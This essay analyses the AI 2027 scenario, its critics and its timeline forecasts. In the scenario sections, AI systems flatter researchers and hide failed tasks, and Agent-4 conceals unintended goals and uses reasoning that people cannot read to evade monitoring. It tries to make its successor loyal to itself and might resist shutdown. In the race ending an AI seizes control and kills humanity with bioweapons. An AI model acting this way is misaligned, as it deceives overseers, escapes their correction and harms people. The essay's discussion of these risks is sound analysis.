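In mid-2025 companies sell AI agents that can order a burrito or add up the expenses in a spreadsheet, but they often get it wrong and few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better and sometimes save a programmer days of work, so OpenBrain trains its next model, Agent-1, to excel at AI research, using about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 needed. This plan depends on unreliable agents still being useful for research, which is plausible because skilled staff can break the work into small pieces and check the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

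By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress, so overall progress would speed up by about 25% if the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

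Later versions of Agent-1 double the pace of algorithmic progress, Agent-2 triples it in January 2027, and Agent-4 raises it about fiftyfold that autumn. These multipliers make research faster but don't add to what there is to discover. AI 2027 gives an example in which human researchers would run out of ways to make a model cheaper after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days. The story therefore depends on a large stock of undiscovered improvements, enough to reach superintelligence.

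It also depends on those improvements coming without many more experiments. Agent-4 runs as some 300,000 automated researchers. If they replaced 5,000 people and shared the same chips, each would have a sixtieth as much computing power for testing ideas as each person had. This is why so many researchers speed up progress only fiftyfold in the story.

### The theft

China starts with about 12% of the world's AI computing power and models about six months behind OpenBrain's. In mid-2026 its leader begins to merge the country's AI companies around one of them, DeepCent, which soon has almost half of China's computing power, or about 6% of the world's. Chinese spies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

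In the scenario, the theft succeeds because OpenBrain's defences can stop criminal gangs but not governments. About 5% of its staff work on security, and the company mostly blocks measures that would slow research. The story also depends on China being able to use the stolen model despite having far fewer chips to run it on. Otherwise, the theft would do little to narrow the gap, and American officials would have less reason to fear a pause later in the year.

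### How Agent-4 goes wrong

OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of goals and rules, the "Spec". Its researchers can watch how a model behaves, but they can't look inside it and see why. They therefore can't tell whether a model has learned to value honesty or only to be honest when someone can check, because the difference would show only in cases nobody can check. Agent-1 shows early warning signs. It flatters the researchers, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task.

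Monitoring becomes much harder when the AI systems switch from reasoning in English to "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry more information than words but that people can't read. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats this as the pivotal technical choice because it makes the systems more capable but hides their reasoning and their messages to one another from researchers. Agent-4 develops goals that OpenBrain did not intend, hides them, and uses its job as chief researcher to try to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

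This part of the story depends on three conditions. Training has to give Agent-4 stable goals that it pursues over months, since bad habits alone would not produce a plan. OpenBrain has to gain enough from neuralese to give up reading its models' reasoning. The company also has to let Agent-4 design its own replacement, which managers might well do if no human could do the work as fast.

### One committee, two endings

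OpenBrain's safety staff, helped by the older Agent-3, find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but they can't prove it. An oversight committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is close behind, and its decision determines which of the two endings follows.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 finishes its research, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the people meant to supervise it. An AI called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

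This ending needs an AI that can gain enormous physical power in a few years. Alexander compares its rapid factory-building to Willow Run, a wartime plant where Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, and Alexander admits he is sceptical. He is less worried about the dispute over whether AI could become superhumanly persuasive. The authors "weakly" predicted that it could, but he thinks the plot would work without superhuman persuasion.

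In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers use a new lie detector to find that it has been deceiving them, and they shut it down. OpenBrain then builds models that reason in English, and simpler AI systems monitor that reasoning. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. China does not slow down. Its AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it has far less computing power than the American AI and has to bargain with it.

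Almost everyone survives in the slowdown ending, but a handful of people end up in charge of the technology. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about *AI 2040*, describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Their description is fair, and it makes the second ending much less attractive than the word "slowdown" suggests.

The slowdown also depends on Agent-4 letting itself be stopped, a weakness that Wei Dai pointed out and Kokotajlo had decided to leave in. Kokotajlo argued that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might cut off its shared memory before it could react. Dai replied that the planning and testing for such an operation would be hard to hide from the system responsible for cybersecurity. Kokotajlo said that none of the ways Dai suggested Agent-4 could resist had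 come up in the group's war games, but accepted that they were plausible. He also suggested that the objection might just make the hopeful slowdown ending less likely, which would not undermine the race ending.

*AI 2027* also assumes that OpenBrain can pause without losing its lead, and puts its American rivals three to nine months behind. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, which prompted AI Futures Project to publish *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario a company that paused alone for a few months would lose its lead, so a useful pause would have to cover all three companies.

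### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 forwards, one period at a time, as he had done in 2021, then threw the draft away and did it again. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

The two endings of AI 2027 were written in different ways. The race ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending was written toward a good outcome chosen in advance, and AI 2027 says in a footnote that this was harder because the story had to get there from a difficult position. The race ending therefore has a better claim to be a forecast than the slowdown ending, which is closer to a demonstration that survival is possible.

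The group's tabletop exercises could reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, but they couldn't show how often real officials would make those moves. The exchange with Dai shows that the players missed some too. Alexander rewrote the text, and the authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

Alexander thinks many readers overlooked the five research supplements, which in his view turn a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. The table compares them with the plot.

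| Part of the story | Supplement | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and training runs | Compute | Whether companies keep spending |
| Arrival of superhuman programmers | Timelines | Which trends continue, and for how long |
| From there to superintelligence | Takeoff | How far skill can replace experiments |
| China's theft of a model | Security | Which model, and when |
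| Agent-4's hidden goals | AI goals | Which goals, and how firmly it holds them |
| The committee, the politics and the world after 2027 | None | Nearly everything |

AI 2027 says that OpenBrain's new data centres could carry out a training run of 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. If OpenBrain used 2.5 million H100 chips, the number given for its campuses in late 2025, each would have to do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H100's top speed, so the claim is reasonable. AI 2027 also calls this run a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, but on its own figures the run is 500 times larger.

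The takeoff supplement rests on weaker evidence. It reports that most of the AI researchers asked expected to work somewhat faster with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. In the story, many such gains then build on one another. Researchers can make an informed guess about an ordinary assistant, but they have no experience working with 300,000 systems more capable than themselves.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends in straight lines. In their scenario for 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. They call this pace roughly their median guess and add that events could plausibly run five times slower or faster, which means that year's changes might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

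That range matters a great deal politically. Alexander infers from the story that campaigners and legislators would have no time to act, leaving safety to perhaps ten people inside the companies. That follows if the decisive events fit into a few months, but five years would leave time for two congressional elections, new laws and perhaps a treaty. The idea that a single committee settles the future therefore depends on a pace that the authors consider very uncertain.

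### Whether two endings amount to advice

*AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives its goal as accuracy. A footnote distances it from writers who disguise a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true. *AI 2027* also says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

This disclaimer is believable, since nobody would recommend the race ending, and the slowdown ending leaves very few people in control. Kokotajlo has also said that the story "depicts an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", and that he and his colleagues would expect a competent government to act differently. The scenario is therefore not evidence that its authors want the president to hand OpenBrain its rivals' computers.

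But AI 2027 does imply advice, because its two endings divide at one decision. It claims that almost everyone dies if the committee carries on, and that most people live if it slows down. Readers who believe this and want to live will conclude, without being told, that the committee should slow down.

Alexander, one of the authors, hoped for something like this. When real researchers debate whether to let their models think in neuralese, he hopes they will remember that this decision doomed humanity in the story. He says he speaks only for himself, but his hope fits the foreword, where the group says it wants to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The authors can want to influence decisions without endorsing any policy in the plot.

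The advice is only as good as the causal claim behind it, which the story can't establish. AI 2027 describes one course of events for each decision. A committee that slowed down might still fail because Agent-4 escaped first, and a committee that carried on might be lucky with Agent-5. To know how much slowing down helps, a reader would need the chance of disaster under each choice, which the endings don't give. The advice to keep models' reasoning readable is better supported, because people can't check reasoning they can't read, whatever happens in 2027.

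### Vance and the warning about China

JD Vance, the US vice president, read *AI 2027* within weeks of its publication. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast in May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Vance came on the same podcast, he said he had not listened to that episode but had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause as well, and that Americans would then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

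The blogger SE Gyges, who published a long critique of *AI 2027* in August 2025, used this answer in the debate that followed. Gyges argued that, whatever the authors intended, readers broadly took the essay as a recommendation and as a cautionary tale about competition with China. In Gyges's view, the thriller plot overwhelmed the message about safety. Gyges said the essay had "failed completely" if its aim was to make the White House take a pause seriously.

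Another participant read the same answer as a success. American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so the participant found it remarkable that a vice president did not dismiss a pause outright. Gyges replied that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China.

Vance's answer can't settle the argument, because Douthat's question referred to the arms race, which Vance had already brought up, and nobody knows what Vance would have said without reading the essay. The answer does show that a powerful reader could finish *AI 2027* with his main worry about a pause intact, even though the slowdown ending addresses it. In that ending, China keeps going, and the United States still comes out ahead because it has far more computing power.

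A defender of the scenario made a similar point to Gyges. China refuses to pause in both endings, so the outcome depends on the American decision, and racing kills everyone, Americans included. On this reading, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first if the builder can't control it.

Gyges replied that only the American AI ever turns out to be controllable. This is a fair criticism of the story's design. In the race ending, an American victory is clearly worthless without control, but in the slowdown ending, the only one where people survive, making AI safe and making America win become the same goal. The defender mentioned a case that would have separated the two, in which China slows down and makes its AI safe while the United States races and fails. AI 2027 does not include that ending, and a reader like Vance could easily have learned something different from it.

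Gyges's second explanation for the emphasis on China was that it suits OpenAI. The fictional OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer, leads all its rivals and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges suggested that Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's worldview while working there, but did not accuse him of promoting the company deliberately. A researcher who knew Kokotajlo before he took that job called this ridiculous, because Kokotajlo already held broadly similar views then and was later willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

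The charge of bias would matter more if it identified a mistake. Gyges did make technical objections, but one rested on a misreading. Gyges took the 50% speed-up as a lead over other companies, when AI 2027 compares OpenBrain with an OpenBrain that had no AI help. Gyges conceded the error but still doubted that coding assistants would speed up research by that much.

The authors responded to these reactions partly by writing more. Kokotajlo said the group was working on a new branch that would show a competent government. In 2026 it published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown so that neither has to pause alone.

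### Buterin's reply: what if the defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he leaves the dispute over dates aside and asks why the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Even in its race ending, *AI 2027* predicts that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that people with medicine that good should be hard to kill with a virus.

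In discussing the biological attack, he estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that told people immediately that they were infected, so that they could isolate, might cut it by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system could add a factor of one and a half. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18.

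A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a reduction of that size would be about enough to stop it from spreading. But the multiplication is valid only if the measures don't overlap, and people who isolate immediately gain less from clean air in the office. An AI could also design a pathogen that spreads better than measles or evades the tests.

Buterin thinks even an imperfect defence could deter an attack, because an AI already in a strong position would have a lot to lose and would hesitate if there were a good chance of even partial failure. He accepts that a biological war would still be extremely dangerous.

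His defence would also fail if Consensus-1 already controlled the police and defences of every country, could hack them all at once, or controlled what people read so completely that nobody bothered to prepare.

On hacking, he expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, because programmers with superhuman bug-finders could fix their software before releasing it. He supports this partly with thin evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code that he took from an AI research tool's survey. His neater argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the machines that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes.

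To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and work only for them. Each person would then have an adviser slightly less capable than the manipulator. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, since their decisions matter most.

Buterin's case depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. But Alexander had already argued that openly available models are a year or two behind the leaders, so if the intelligence explosion takes only that long, they will be little better than today's best systems when the leading AI becomes superintelligent. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. His case also requires the second-strongest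 AI to be on humanity's side, and in *AI 2027* the obvious candidate, China's, is misaligned too.

Alexander takes the gap largely as given, but Buterin thinks policy can change it. His advice therefore only partly overlaps with the slowdown ending. He wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supports alignment research and more openness from AI companies. But he opposes racing China and blanket hostility to open models, and he calls for much more effort on defences that make the world less vulnerable.

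AI 2027 and Buterin differ most over what to do with the computing power. In the slowdown ending, the president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' chips so that it can be careful without losing its lead. Buterin fears that building up one dominant AI would leave people unable to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Concentrating the chips makes sense if the committee can be confident that it has fixed the leading model. But if it has missed something, people would need other AI systems to defend themselves, and the projects that were shut down might have produced them.

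## AI 2027's timeline model, its critics and its record so far

Most of the technical criticism of *AI 2027* has been about its dates, which Buterin left aside. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and the rest of the plot follows from that. The case for the date is in a supplement by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, with extra forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

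*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, so it is an easier milestone than AGI.

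### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of AI 2027's two timeline methods extends a trend in AI models' time horizons, measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The method estimates how many times the horizon must double from 15 minutes to reach that of a superhuman coder, and how long those doublings will take.

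Of the two forecasters, Jurkovic set the target at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not always experts. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's target is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16.

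METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and of 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up research. A program drew values from these ranges thousands of times, and the resulting spread of arrival dates was the forecast.

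Without any of those adjustments, Lifland's 16 doublings would take about six years if each took 4.5 months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in 2031. Later disagreement was mostly about whether the doublings would get shorter, which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%.

### Why the starting point hardly matters

To model an accelerating trend, they made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the one after that about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings, in months, is

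4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table compares this curve with a steady trend and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Months after March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time |
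|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After one year the curves would be hard to tell apart using METR's measurements, but after three years they differ by a factor of about 150.

On the accelerating curve, Lifland's 16 doublings take 37 months. Suppose that AI in March 2025 could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds. That is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so AI would need about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years on the steady trend but only eight months on the accelerating curve, where all doublings, however many there are, fit into 45 months. Raising the target from ten years of work to a thousand also makes little difference, adding only four months.

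A Reddit user made the nanosecond change in the published code. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, according to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs use steady or slowing trends.

The first doubling period and the rate of shrinkage do matter on this curve. Starting with METR's longer-run figure of 7 months would move the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months away to 70. With the original first doubling period, but each doubling taking 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, it would be 90 months away. The April 2025 model had a range for the doubling period but used exactly 10% in every accelerating run, and the supplement did not derive that number.

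### Benchmarks and the gaps that remain

Lifland gave more weight to the other method. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. A score of 1.5 would beat roughly 95% of human attempts, and the best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach 1.5, listed what such a system still couldn't do, and guessed how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close each gap.

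| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Adding medians gives only a rough total for lopsided ranges like these, but the sums of about 43, 33 and 75 months show how far apart the forecasters were. Much of the difference comes from their estimates for work without automatic tests. RE-Bench lets a system check its score at any time, and AI agents checked theirs about ten times as often as human experts did. Jurkovic thought skill at long projects would mostly carry over to vaguer work, but FutureSearch doubted it.

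No existing benchmark could test most of these guesses. In the discussion under *Comments on AI 2027*, an early critic objected that the whole approach has a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had always been obviously far from real programming, but accepted chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence, as a warning. The last row of the table allows for undiscovered gaps, though the forecasters could only guess how large they would be.

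This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After the forecasters adjusted for factors the models left out, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch added a year because governments might intervene, a war might disrupt supplies, or the companies might stumble or put other products ahead of coding. None of the supplement's final medians was 2027, although each forecaster gave that year a substantial chance.

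### What titotal found in the code

titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist, published the critique in June 2025 after reading the model's roughly 300 lines of code. It is almost as long as the supplement. The reply came in two stages, a comment within hours and then a long post in December, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The clearest error was in how the model accounted for AI speeding up research. In Lifland's version, the speed-up factor starts at 1.1 and rises to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran the calculation back to 2022 and got about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down at the time. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

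AI Futures Project agreed that this was a bug. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the entire value. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, where he had intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Research in the simulation therefore sped up far too early. The correction made the time-horizon method's median date about nine months later.

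titotal also discovered that the simulation never used the curve the supplement had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026, but the program used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised because the ranges were in one of the supplement's tables. The authors accepted that the text had been unclear and rewrote it. They also accepted that they had joined the RE-Bench part to the time-horizon part badly.

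The fit itself had a weakness that Lifland and Jurkovic did not concede. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and data from before the curve flattens can't show where it is. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the resulting curve put AI near its maximum already. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, well above the best human, and defended this as a judgement based on METR's estimates of the highest possible scores. The judgement is reasonable, but it guarantees that their curve will eventually pass the best human.

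The timelines model had not produced the curve in the graph that most people saw. The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, not 10%. The original version showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse. Alexander and Kokotajlo had pointed to new METR results near the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call.

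AI Futures Project apologised for the graph and later found another bug in it. It also argued that the mistake had understated its case. The model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so the new results would have looked even more impressive against the actual path. That is probably right, but readers could not have known it from the graph.

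The authors paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had suggested other improvements. The corrections, along with a few changes the authors made themselves, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but later added that it plausibly would.

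They describe corrections of this size as normal in a young field, but these nearly doubled the wait from the model's original forecast of less than two and a half years. A 30% chance is high enough to justify preparing for 2027, but it's a much weaker forecast than the original.

### The dispute over the accelerating curve

The dispute over the shape of the curve remains unresolved. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Six hypothetical models, each with a rationale for ignoring some of the data, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team said they liked that part of the critique and would happily have published it themselves.

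AI Futures Project dropped one of its reasons for expecting acceleration, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training. titotal had shown that this would make the true trend slower than it looked. But the group came to think acceleration more likely overall, and in December it said it should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance.

AI 2027 gives two reasons why AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, might grow faster than a steady doubling. First, an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon measured against people would be infinite, which a steady doubling never reaches. Second, planning, splitting up a project and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills carry over from one long project to another. Going from a horizon of one year to two may therefore take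 less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

If such an AI is possible, the argument from infinite horizons implies that growth must speed up at some point, but not that this starts at 15 minutes or before a superhuman coder arrives. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that a programmer may do only about ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Lifland also expects most of the acceleration to come later, once horizons reach weeks or months. When he estimated the difficulty of different jumps without looking at their implications for the model, he got doublings about 7% shorter at the low end and 30% shorter at the high end. He concluded that his curve was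 too aggressive for short tasks.

The authors also answer the nanosecond test. They say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the starting doubling period too, because the doubling period depends on how capable the AI is. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, those near 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 16 years each. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would then delay the superhuman coder by about 160 years, rather than eight months.

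This makes the curve coherent, but the curve then depends heavily on the current doubling period, which could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 7 months according to METR's data. It also has strange consequences later on, such as the horizon rising from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks with the median numbers. titotal asked what could change inside a company in that time, since it could not add many chips, staff or data, and the model counts AI's own research contribution separately.

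### Whether the publicity outran the checking

titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and one YouTube video about it drew millions of views. titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise. The complaint is that people treat "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research, attach them to a short story and promote them on podcasts, and that some readers have based life decisions on the result.

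AI Futures Project replied that the front page had only ever called the scenario "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback, and had compared the task to predicting a third world war. It also argued that people can't avoid forecasting, since someone deciding whether to go to law school relies on a guess about when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a date. It said that a flawed model combined with intuition should do better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party reply, takes a similar view, accepting titotal's technical points but not the philosophical conclusions.

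That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify leaving readers unsure how much of the result is intuition. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the supplement "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which readers should have been told in April.

The timelines write-up also got less checking than the scenario. One of the authors later said that almost none of the people who read drafts of the scenario had looked at the write-up, and that it got perhaps 5% as much effort. The FutureSearch forecasters reviewed it mainly to estimate the inputs, and nobody raised titotal's objections before publication. Outsiders could find the errors because the authors had published the code, but they did so only after the essay had become famous.

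Kokotajlo has since explained that he chose 2027 early on because it was his own median for AGI, based partly on a crude early version of the benchmarks method. The team then wrote the story and the supplements side by side, using the timelines model mostly as a sanity check. Errors in the model therefore do less damage to the scenario, because they don't remove his original reasons for the date. But many readers took the model as independent evidence for 2027, which it never was.

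In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal and praised the critique's detail. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the review, someone who had helped with *AI 2027* objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title, arguing that few accessible works try so hard to be convincing only if their claims are true. That may well be true of how the story was written, but it is less true of the public graph.

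### The year in the title

The later modelling moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028 shortly before publication. The team considered moving the whole story back a year but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a long time and changed none of the implications. A footnote on the front page explained that 2027 was closer to the team's mode. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

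These caveats were accurate, but the title was much easier to remember. In April 2025 Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, was already predicting a backlash over the dates. Even careful readers got the dates wrong. Zvi, for example, wrote in his review that events since publication had led Kokotajlo to move his median from 2027 to 2028, but it had been 2028 when the essay came out.

A note in AI 2027's foreword, dated 22 November 2025, described the authors' medians as "somewhat longer" than 2027. That is fair for Kokotajlo's median of 2028 but understates the gap for Lifland, whose median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The mode also depended on the method, which the word "our" obscures. With Lifland's numbers, the original time-horizon model had its mode in 2026 and the benchmarks model in 2027.

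### Forecasts since April 2025

The table shows how the medians moved.

| Forecast | Published | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, superhuman coder, time-horizon method | April 2025 | August 2027 |
| Same, after his own update | May 2025 | February 2029 |
| Same, with the reported errors fixed | December 2025 | November 2029 |
| Lifland, superhuman coder, benchmarks method | April 2025 | December 2028 |
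| Same, after his own update | May 2025 | March 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | April 2025 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 |

The largest change in May 2025 was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further discovery tends to need more research effort. It added 13 months to the time-horizon method's forecast and 8 to the benchmarks method's. Another change let the acceleration begin later in a run, not always at the start, which added five months to the time-horizon method's forecast. After the update, 2027 was still the most likely year under the time-horizon method and was roughly tied with 2028 under the benchmarks method. Lifland could therefore move his median by more than a year and still call 2027 a leading candidate.

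On 31 December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new one, the AI Futures Model. In the new model, each doubling is still shorter than the last, but by a median of 8% instead of 10%. By then the project had also raised its estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. In the simple formula, those numbers give an infinite horizon after about 72 months instead of 45. The new model is more complicated, but this calculation shows how the project could become more confident in acceleration while moving its dates later.

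The revisions have gone in both directions. Lifland says his expected date got earlier while he was building the original model, before the May update moved it later. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, close to their original figure. With the 8% rate, that would bring the infinite horizon back to about 53 months.

The summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the modelling in both halves of the forecast. Each author now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the new model's equivalent milestone, by weighting three methods, including one based on how much AI already speeds up research. For the period afterwards, the update takes into account that a company must train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The forecasts assume that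 companies go as fast as technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow down, a missed date won't show that the model was wrong.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. On average, progress had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so a real year brought about eight months of the scenario's progress. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70% to 90%.

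AI 2027 places its superhuman coder in March 2027, nearly two years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that milestone would arrive around March 2028. At 75% it would arrive in late 2027, and at 90% in the spring of 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which nothing guarantees, and the authors treat the comparison as one extra method among several. Still, the record so far fits a delay of months better than one of many years.

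The scores behind the average varied widely. The lowest, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount AI tools speed up research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog that had assessed *AI 2027*, one of the authors explained that this score mostly reflects a revised estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their original estimate was too high because, when they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

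An invented example shows how this can sharply lower a score. Suppose the authors believed that tools gave a 10% speed-up at the start of the year and predicted 25% by the end. They later learn that the speed-up started at 5% and reached 12%. Measured from their original starting point, it rose 2 of the predicted 15 points, or 13% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected starting point, it rose 7 points, or 47% of the predicted pace. The authors used the original estimate, which made their forecast look worse.

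The financial predictions did better. Revenue and company valuations together scored 80%, and the author commenting at Second Thoughts said revenue was ahead of the scenario. But revenue is a less direct sign than uplift that a superhuman coder is approaching, so a critic who cares about automated research could weight the same results differently and report a pace much lower than 65%.

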